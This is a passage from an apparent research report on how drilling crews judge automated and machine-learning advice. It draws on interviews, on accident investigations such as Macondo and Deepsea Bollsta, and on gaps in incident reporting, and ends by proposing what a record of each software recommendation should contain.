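- Nine, mostly from the rig and the centre itself, doubted that it would improve decisions or reduce workload. They agreed that people watching a screen lose their feeling for what is happening on the rig.
- Four, including three of the centre's staff, were even more positive than the managers.

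When the researchers repeated the exercise at the end of the project, the critics' concerns had narrowed mainly to pay and workload, and they rejected the idea that managers would use the centre to spy on people. But the number of offshore workers taking part had fallen from 15 to 6, while the number from the onshore operations team had fallen only from 13 to 11. Some of the change in views may therefore reflect the change in who took part.

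The researchers pointed out that remote work depends more on trust but offers fewer chances to build it, since trust usually grows through repeated in-person contact. A driller who has worked with an engineer may be able to tell from a phone call how worried that engineer is. If a stranger passes on a program's recommendation, the driller has to judge both the program and how carefully the stranger checked it.

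### Interviews about AI advice

No interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked drillers how they judge advice from machine learning or a language model. The nearest studies are about how companies adopt AI, and none is specific to drilling. Almazrouei (2025) interviewed 15 people about AI's effect on ADNOC's operations. Alsulaity (2024), in *Business model transformation in oil and gas industry in UAE*, interviewed 11 operational engineers, four project managers and three senior managers, and emphasised learning from earlier AI projects. Al Sulaity (2025), in *Driving Digital Transformation in the Oil and Gas Sector*, covers the same three levels of staff and probably uses the same interviews.

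In gas lift, engineers inject gas into a well to help oil reach the surface. In written comments collected for a 2025 thesis on the technique, experts emphasised whether an AI system's explanations were technically valid, while less experienced users cared more about clarity and having enough information. Clear explanations could therefore be more persuasive to less experienced users, who are also less able to check them.

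Ships' officers and other maritime professionals have similar worries. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) describes a survey about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Participants valued its help with decisions and situation awareness, but worried about unreliable AI, over-reliance and loss of expertise. Their trust stayed stable across scenarios, while their ratings of the explanations varied more. Trust may therefore depend only weakly on the quality of a particular explanation, although a questionnaire cannot show what people would do on a ship's bridge.

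Managers' attitudes also affect how crews treat advice. An industry speaker quoted by Drilling Contractor (2026) praised a rig crew for following machine-learning recommendations that seemed counterintuitive, including less weight on the bit and faster rotation. The speaker reported drilling 33% faster than on the previous best well and said there was "no bias in the system". But a model trained on earlier wells can learn the habits of the crews who drilled them. This crew may have been right to follow the surprising advice, but a crew that hears only the success story may conclude that managers expect them to set their doubts aside.

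Jan Tore Ludvigsen, Equinor's head of organisational safety and human factors, is more cautious in Havtil's *AI on human terms*, calling critical thinking and human control "crucial to success". He also said that a company cannot introduce technology and expect people to adapt to it. He is stating policy, and Equinor's handling of Novos shows how practice can fall short of it.

### Remedies, and whether anyone has tested them

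Participants and project teams proposed or tried several remedies. The evidence for them is mostly favourable opinion.

| Remedy | Who wanted or tried it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Involving users from the start | One of the projects studied by Holen and colleagues | Participants thought it helped; no controlled comparison |
| Simulator practice at the system's limits | Drilling crews interviewed by Holen and colleagues | Users and developers valued one full-scale facility; no measured effect on takeovers |
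| Changing the software after users object to its advice | Apache | One supervisor became more positive; no measured effect on decisions |
| Fewer screens that change with the task | Equinor | Virtual tests of early designs only |

The case for involving users is the best supported. Johnsen, Holen and colleagues concluded that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with users. Their report for the regulator, *Automation and autonomous systems*, led to the Holen paper. Well-defined tasks are also easier to automate, so user involvement may not fully explain the success. Involving users also costs money. People on the project that involved users early told Holen and colleagues that a fixed-price contract would have been a problem, because new needs kept emerging.

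Crews wanted simulator practice for the rare situations in which the automation reaches its limits and hands over control. They also wanted to practise as a team. Companies found this expensive and hard to prioritise. Timing may also matter. Drillers on the installation that Sætren studied had simulator training, but one still reverted to conventional habits months later. A developer there wanted future projects to train the whole crew, closer to the start of drilling. Researchers could test the effect of timing by giving some crews a refresher course just before they start drilling and comparing how well crews with and without it take over in the simulator.

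Feedback on rejected advice would be easy to collect, because the driller could choose a reason from a short list or explain the rejection at the end of the shift. Someone would have to check those reasons against the well's records before the developers changed the software. Otherwise, the developers might remove the advice that crews dislike most, including some that crews need.

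## Accident investigations, and the incidents that are not recorded

Interviews can explain why a driller rejected a recommendation, but they rarely establish what was happening in the well at the time. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this from sensor records, inspections and testimony, and can show where somebody could have prevented the accident. They cannot show how often crews catch the same fault before it does harm, because nobody investigates most of those cases.

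### When automatic pressure control fails

On the rig Maersk Gallant, a sensor failed during managed pressure drilling (MPD), and the automatic control system opened the pressure-control valve too far. Pressure in the well fell far below its intended level before the drilling crew understood the situation. Ottermo and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF describe the event in one sentence, without giving the date, the size of any influx or the reading that revealed the fault. The system was a closed-loop controller, not an AI adviser, so the crew had no recommendation to accept or refuse.

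*Well Control Event in Exploration Drilling using MPD* (Napier-Sewell, 2020) gives a fuller account of a similar failure on an exploration well, drawn from a lesson shared by the producers' association IOGP, but does not name the rig. The crew was pulling pipe out of the well while software held the pressure at the bottom constant. The software relied on a single pressure sensor at the surface. When that sensor failed, the valve opened completely, the well pressure fell below the formation pressure, and 800 litres of fluid entered the well. The driller then closed the blowout preventer.

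A fully open valve suggests that the reading had stuck above its target. In the earlier example, the biased sensor lowered the well pressure by only 1.0 megapascal, because its false reading returned to the target. The software cannot bring down a frozen reading, so it keeps opening the valve until it reaches its limit. A frozen reading can therefore do more damage than a biased one, but it should be easier to spot, because the valve moves a long way while the pressure curve stays flat.

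The 800-litre influx was about 5 barrels, half the smallest gain that Fraser and colleagues thought a crew could reliably detect from the tank level. Napier-Sewell credits the crew's careful monitoring for the quick response but does not say which reading alerted them.

Napier-Sewell (2026), in *Lessons Learned*, describes another case, in which the fault was in the valves' electrical controls, not the sensors. Loose fuses caused it while the crew was slowing the pumps. The valves should have stayed where they were, but investigators concluded that the controls were set to "fail open".

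| Step | Maersk Gallant | Exploration well (2020 account) | Loose fuses (2026 account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Failed sensor | Failed sensor, with no backup | Electrical fault in the valve controls |
| Control action | Valve opened too far | Valve opened fully | Valves opened |
| Effect | Well pressure fell too low | Influx of 800 litres | Well pressure too low for about 6–7 minutes |
| Recovery | Crew worked out what was wrong | Driller closed the well | Crew closed the well |

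IOGP recommends at least three pressure sensors, with software that compares them and excludes one whose reading differs from the others. If they read 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0 megapascals, the software can ignore the 4.0 and alert the crew. More sensors would not have helped with the loose fuses, because the measurements were correct. A valve that held its position would have reduced the pressure loss, but it would not have been entirely safe, since the valve normally has to close as the pumps slow down. Safe Mode Management therefore selects a holding state to suit the operation in progress.

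### Macondo: a diagnosis that nobody tested

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas blew out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico as the rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave. Eleven people died. The instruments had given a warning, but people explained it away. No AI system or automated adviser contributed to this misdiagnosis.

Earlier that day, the crew had run a negative pressure test to check that the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure in the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement is sound, the pressure at the surface stays at zero after the crew releases it, and nothing flows.

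According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, and each time it came back, finally reaching about 1,400 psi. The crew then watched the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. Its pressure stayed at zero, and nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes. Both pipes led to the same space in the well, so they should have shown the same pressure.

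Survivors recalled that a supervisor attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect". By this explanation, heavy fluid above the blowout preventer's closed rubber seal was pressing on the seal and squeezing the fluid underneath. The crew and BP's representatives accepted the result from the kill line and declared the test a success.

The crew could have tested the explanation against readings they already had. Pressure from the seal would have reached the kill line as well as the drill pipe, but the kill line showed none. A leaking well and a blocked kill line would together have produced the readings the crew saw. The crew needed to find out why the pressures in the two pipes differed before treating the zero reading on the kill line as proof that the well was sound.

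Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015), in *Everything was fine*, examined why the wrong conclusion had seemed reasonable. They sorted evidence from the investigation reports and court testimony by what the crew noticed, how they understood it and what they expected next. The well had passed a different pressure test that morning, so the crew had reason to expect another success. The meeting before the negative test did not cover what to do if it failed. The crew had also pumped 424 barrels of an unusually heavy fluid into the well, and few of them had probably handled so much of it before. The work was six weeks behind schedule.

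This analysis makes the mistake easier to understand, but it cannot establish what each person was thinking. Several of the key people died, so Roberts and colleagues had to infer their reasoning from other people's accounts. A second researcher independently coded two of the reports for the first part of the test. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, but the first researcher had trained the second.

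The crew had further chances to discover the leak after accepting the test. While replacing the heavy mud with seawater, they stopped the pumps for a few minutes, and the pressure in the drill pipe rose by about 250 psi when it should have stayed level. At 9.20 p.m., about half an hour before the first explosion, a senior supervisor phoned the drill floor to ask about the test and was told that everything was fine. SINTEF (2011) lists among the failed barriers that the crew did not recognise the influx until oil and gas had entered the riser, the pipe connecting the seabed to the rig.

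Once the Macondo crew had declared the well sound, they no longer saw a pressure rise as evidence of a leak. Software that proposes a cause could have the same effect, which is a reason to accompany an automated explanation with the check that could refute it, as described earlier. The Macondo crew did run a second check but used it to confirm the explanation they already had, which shows that running a check is not enough.

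### Deepsea Bollsta: gas that the log did not reveal

On 23 September 2025, the rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently plugging an old Equinor well on Norway's Troll field. When the crew cut through a steel casing 160 metres below the seabed, water and gas rushed up onto the drill floor and into the shale shaker room. Havtil reports that about 930 kilograms of gas escaped and that one of the 114 people on board had minor injuries. The gas did not ignite, but Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026) records that it reached an ignitable concentration in both places.

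Gas from the reservoir had leaked past the cement and collected behind the casing. A few days earlier, a contractor had lowered an acoustic tool into the well, partly to check for gas there. The tool measures acoustic impedance, which is the density of a material multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Water has an impedance of about 1.5 million rayls, and gas at such depths has less than a tenth of that, so the two should be easy to tell apart with a correctly calibrated tool.

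The contractor calibrated the tool in a section of the well where everyone assumed there was liquid behind the casing, and entered an expected value of 1.6 million rayls. Havtil found that there was gas behind the casing in this section. If software adjusts its scale until gas reads as 1.6 million rayls, gas elsewhere in the well will look like liquid too. The measured values were lower than expected and twice fell outside the range that the procedure allowed. Nobody followed this up, and Equinor used the log to conclude that there was no free gas.

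Equinor had also never tested whether the method could identify gas behind casing in this way, so the result would have been uncertain even with perfect calibration. Yet the log was the main reason for cutting the casing without first closing the blowout preventer.

This left the well with no working barrier at the moment of the cut. The fluid inside the casing was lighter than the fluid behind it, so it could not hold back the flow. The seal on the blowout preventer was only 160 metres above the cut and took about 45 seconds to close. Any flow faster than about 3.6 metres a second would have passed the seal before it closed, even if the driller had pressed the button immediately. The crew also expected a little fluid to flow back after the cut, so the first sign of trouble could have looked normal. They closed the well soon after they saw the flow.

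Engineers had days to question the log, but the way the work was organised made them less likely to do so. An Equinor rule required crews to close the blowout preventer first if there was a risk of meeting oil or gas and too little time to close it later. Its writers meant it to cover every shallow cut, but those applying it thought that a log showing no gas had removed the risk. The contractor's staff may not have known that their log would determine whether the crew closed the preventer.

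When the crew reviewed the plan, someone asked about cutting with the preventer open, but by then everyone believed there was no gas. The rig was ahead of schedule and planning had fallen behind. Staff reviewed and signed at least four detailed plans the day before the accident. Equipment existed for cutting with the preventer closed, but nobody had ordered it. When the gas arrived, so many alarms sounded in the driller's cabin that the people inside had trouble hearing each other.

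OE Digital's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident* (2026) reports Equinor's view that all safety barriers functioned as intended. This differs from Havtil's account, but the two may refer to different barriers, because the gas detectors and emergency shutdown did respond after the gas had reached the rig. Havtil's finding matters more for oversight because it concerns whether anything would have stopped the gas if the log was wrong. Havtil ordered Equinor to review, by 17 September 2026, how it manages risk in this kind of work, including its use of new methods.

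The failure described in the Bollsta investigation could also happen with AI drilling advice, although the investigation itself does not concern AI advice. An uncertain measurement became a definite statement, "no gas", and people later in the process used that statement to justify removing a safeguard. The out-of-range values were the best evidence against that statement, but the people who decided how to make the cut may never have seen them.

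### Why companies record downtime more reliably than near misses

A release of gas onto a rig is investigated, but there may be no record of a wrong recommendation that the driller ignored. To find out what companies record, Ottermo and colleagues held nine group interviews with 37 people from oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers, followed by a half-day workshop with eight industry representatives. The study covered both automatic control and software that only gives advice. The original Norwegian report dates from 2021, when only a few rigs had automated drilling systems.

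The interviewees said that companies report downtime most systematically. Companies do so because a stopped rig is obvious, the daily drilling report has to account for the time, and somebody has to pay for it. Much of the reporting effort goes into deciding which supplier or system caused the stoppage. Some interviewees said that pressure to shift responsibility and cost could influence reports. A report written to decide who pays may record the lost hours accurately but omit a confusing screen that contributed to the stoppage.

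Other events often go unrecorded. The interviewees mentioned misplaced decimal points, confusion over units, wrong limits supplied by another company and loss of contact with support staff onshore. Crews often resolved unexpected readings by phone, without a written report. Companies recorded some overrides but not others. For example, they typically recorded it when a crew overrode an anti-collision system because a sensor had failed, but rarely when a crew overrode or avoided a function because it tended to cause stoppages.

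Ottermo and colleagues constructed a scenario that shows how misleading software output can go unrecorded. An engineer sees a growing gap between the measured mud volume and the volume a digital twin calculates. The engineer radios the driller, who calls the mud engineer and then the drilling supervisor, and someone may consult the software supplier. If they decide the model is probably inaccurate, drilling continues and they probably won't report anything. If the warning was false, up to five people have spent time on it, but the supplier may have no record to help correct the model. If fluid was in fact entering the well, the first warning might also be missing from the later investigation.

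TapRooT's *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned* describes another MPD well, where small influxes entered during pump stops and the crew did not report them at the time because they did not recognise them. The total gain eventually reached an estimated 306 barrels, about 60 times the influx on the exploration well described above.

Even when people file reports, companies cannot easily compare them because there is no common rule for what to report or how to classify it. Companies often record the cause of a fault in a maintenance system and its consequences in a separate safety system. In one six-month study of a Norwegian offshore facility, staff had chosen "other" or "unknown" as the failure type in more than half of the maintenance notifications. Contracts and commercial secrecy can also prevent suppliers from sharing what they know.

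Suppose one company records 40 of its 50 overrides in a year, while another records 20 of its 200. Judged by these records, the second company would look twice as safe, although it had four times as many overrides. Some interviewees took frequent reports of minor problems as a sign of a good reporting culture, and this example shows why they could be right.

Serious kicks are easier to count because Norwegian companies must report them to the regulator. The Petroleum Safety Authority's *Causal factors and measures for well control incidents* (2023) notes that the potential for major accidents on the Norwegian shelf has declined steadily since 2005, but the contribution from well-control incidents has stayed about the same. This trend cannot show whether automation has helped or done harm, because a count of kicks does not include what the software displayed or how the crew responded.

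A good incident record must also reach other crews. Four months before the Macondo blowout, a Transocean crew at the Bardolino well in the North Sea also misread the signs of a kick. The presidential commission found that Transocean had prepared a warning about the incident, but that it never reached the Deepwater Horizon crew.

### What a useful record would contain

To learn from a piece of advice, a reviewer needs to know what the software received and displayed, how the driller responded and what was happening in the well. The table shows a possible record, using an invented case in which software misdiagnoses a kick as a washout.

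| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The readings used, when each sensor took them, and any gaps | Pump pressure down 300 psi in 10 minutes; return-flow meter out of service |
| Software version | Version of the program and model, with its settings | Version 4.2, updated six days earlier |
| Recommendation | The exact advice, its stated confidence and the time | 02:14: "Probable washout, 80%. Pull pipe." |
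| Displayed evidence | What was on the driller's screens, including alarms | Pressure curve shown; tank level on another screen |
| Human response | What the driller did, when and why | 02:17: stopped the pumps to check for flow |
| Actual well state | The cause, established from independent evidence | Kick; later inspection found no leak in the pipe |
| Outcome | Harm, time lost and any change made afterwards | Well closed at 02:31; nine hours lost; supplier informed |

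A downtime record of this case would list only nine lost hours and a kick, and would omit the wrong advice and the driller's good decision to check for flow. A manager who didn't know the actual state of the well might even count the driller's response as a failure to follow the software.

The software version matters because updates can be frequent, as the roughly 300 changes on the Transocean Enabler showed. To find out whether a new version would repeat the mistake, a supplier has to run both versions on the same input. For a language model, the record also needs to include the full question and answer, since the same model may answer the same question differently the next time.

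Knowing what the screen showed helps a reviewer judge the driller fairly. If the tank level was on the main screen, a driller who accepted the washout diagnosis may have been relying too much on the software. If the level was hidden behind another window, the design deserves more of the blame. But even a copy of the screen cannot show what the driller looked at or understood.

Interviewees reasonably worried that more reporting would distract drillers from the well. If a driller received 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and spent two minutes on a form for each, the forms would take 80 minutes. Requiring a form only after a rejection would take less time, but it would miss every case in which the driller accepted bad advice.

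Automatic logging avoids most of this work. The software can save the first four fields for every recommendation, along with what the driller did and when. The driller would only need to add a reason when something seemed odd, and an engineer onshore could fill in the last two fields later for serious cases and a random sample of the rest. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since a rig recording 6,000 data streams once a second at eight bytes per reading would produce about 4 gigabytes a day.

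Ottermo and colleagues describe drilling recorders that already save readings, commands, screens and alarms. The driller can press a button to mark a moment when something seemed wrong, and the system emails the people responsible, but nobody was formally required to follow up. Some suppliers also counted how often their automation had intervened to prevent a problem. One recorded up to 300 interventions from January to April 2021, or about two and a half a day. These counts include events that caused no downtime, although an intervention is not necessarily a near miss, because the driller might have corrected the problem without help.

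Automatic logging could produce so many minor entries that they bury the important ones, and it will store a faulty sensor's readings as if they were true. Drillers may also fear that managers will use records of their hesitations against them. One supplier's example suggests that this is avoidable. When a piece of equipment behaved unexpectedly, staff used the recorder to trace the problem to a function that should not have been active, and interviewees said that the system was used to improve operations, not to assign blame. A company would need to put that limit in writing before drillers could rely on it.

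Aviation has gone further than drilling. An outside company analyses the data from each flight and reports deviations to the airline. If the deviation is minor, the pilot may only receive an automatic email. NASA also runs a voluntary reporting system that staff from different companies can use. The drilling industry could use an outside analyst too, which would reduce the conflict between suppliers and operating companies over who pays.

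Independent analysis can also reverse a conclusion. Havtil's *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (2020), another SINTEF study, gives the example of Tesla's automatic steering. Early reports indicated that it had reduced crashes by 40%, but a more thorough analysis suggested that crash rates had risen by 59% after the feature was switched on. Drilling suppliers' figures deserve the same scrutiny, which outsiders can provide only if they have access to the records.

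### Incidents involving machine-learning advice

None of the accidents described above involved advice from machine learning, and the AI scenarios in Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* were hypothetical. Machine-learning advice may have contributed to other incidents without being identified, because most such cases would be hard to recognise in current records.

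When a driller follows wrong advice, the record normally contains the driller's action. If a pipe gets stuck after the driller follows a recommendation to drill faster, the incident may be recorded as poor hole cleaning or a procedural error. The report will omit the advice unless the investigator asks where the speed came from and the software has kept its recommendation. According to Ottermo and colleagues, companies had no category for incidents in automated and other digital control systems, so a search for them could find nothing even though they were in the database under "other".

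A simple calculation shows how little an absence of published cases can prove. Suppose that wrong advice contributed to 20 incidents, that crews reported 30% of them, that 20% of those reports mentioned the advice, and that companies published 10% of the reports that did. The expected number of published cases would be

20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12

There would be an 89% chance of finding no published case. These percentages are invented, and the true number of incidents could also be zero. To tell whether incidents are absent or just unpublished, companies would need to log advice routinely and count how often crews used it, including the times when nothing went wrong.
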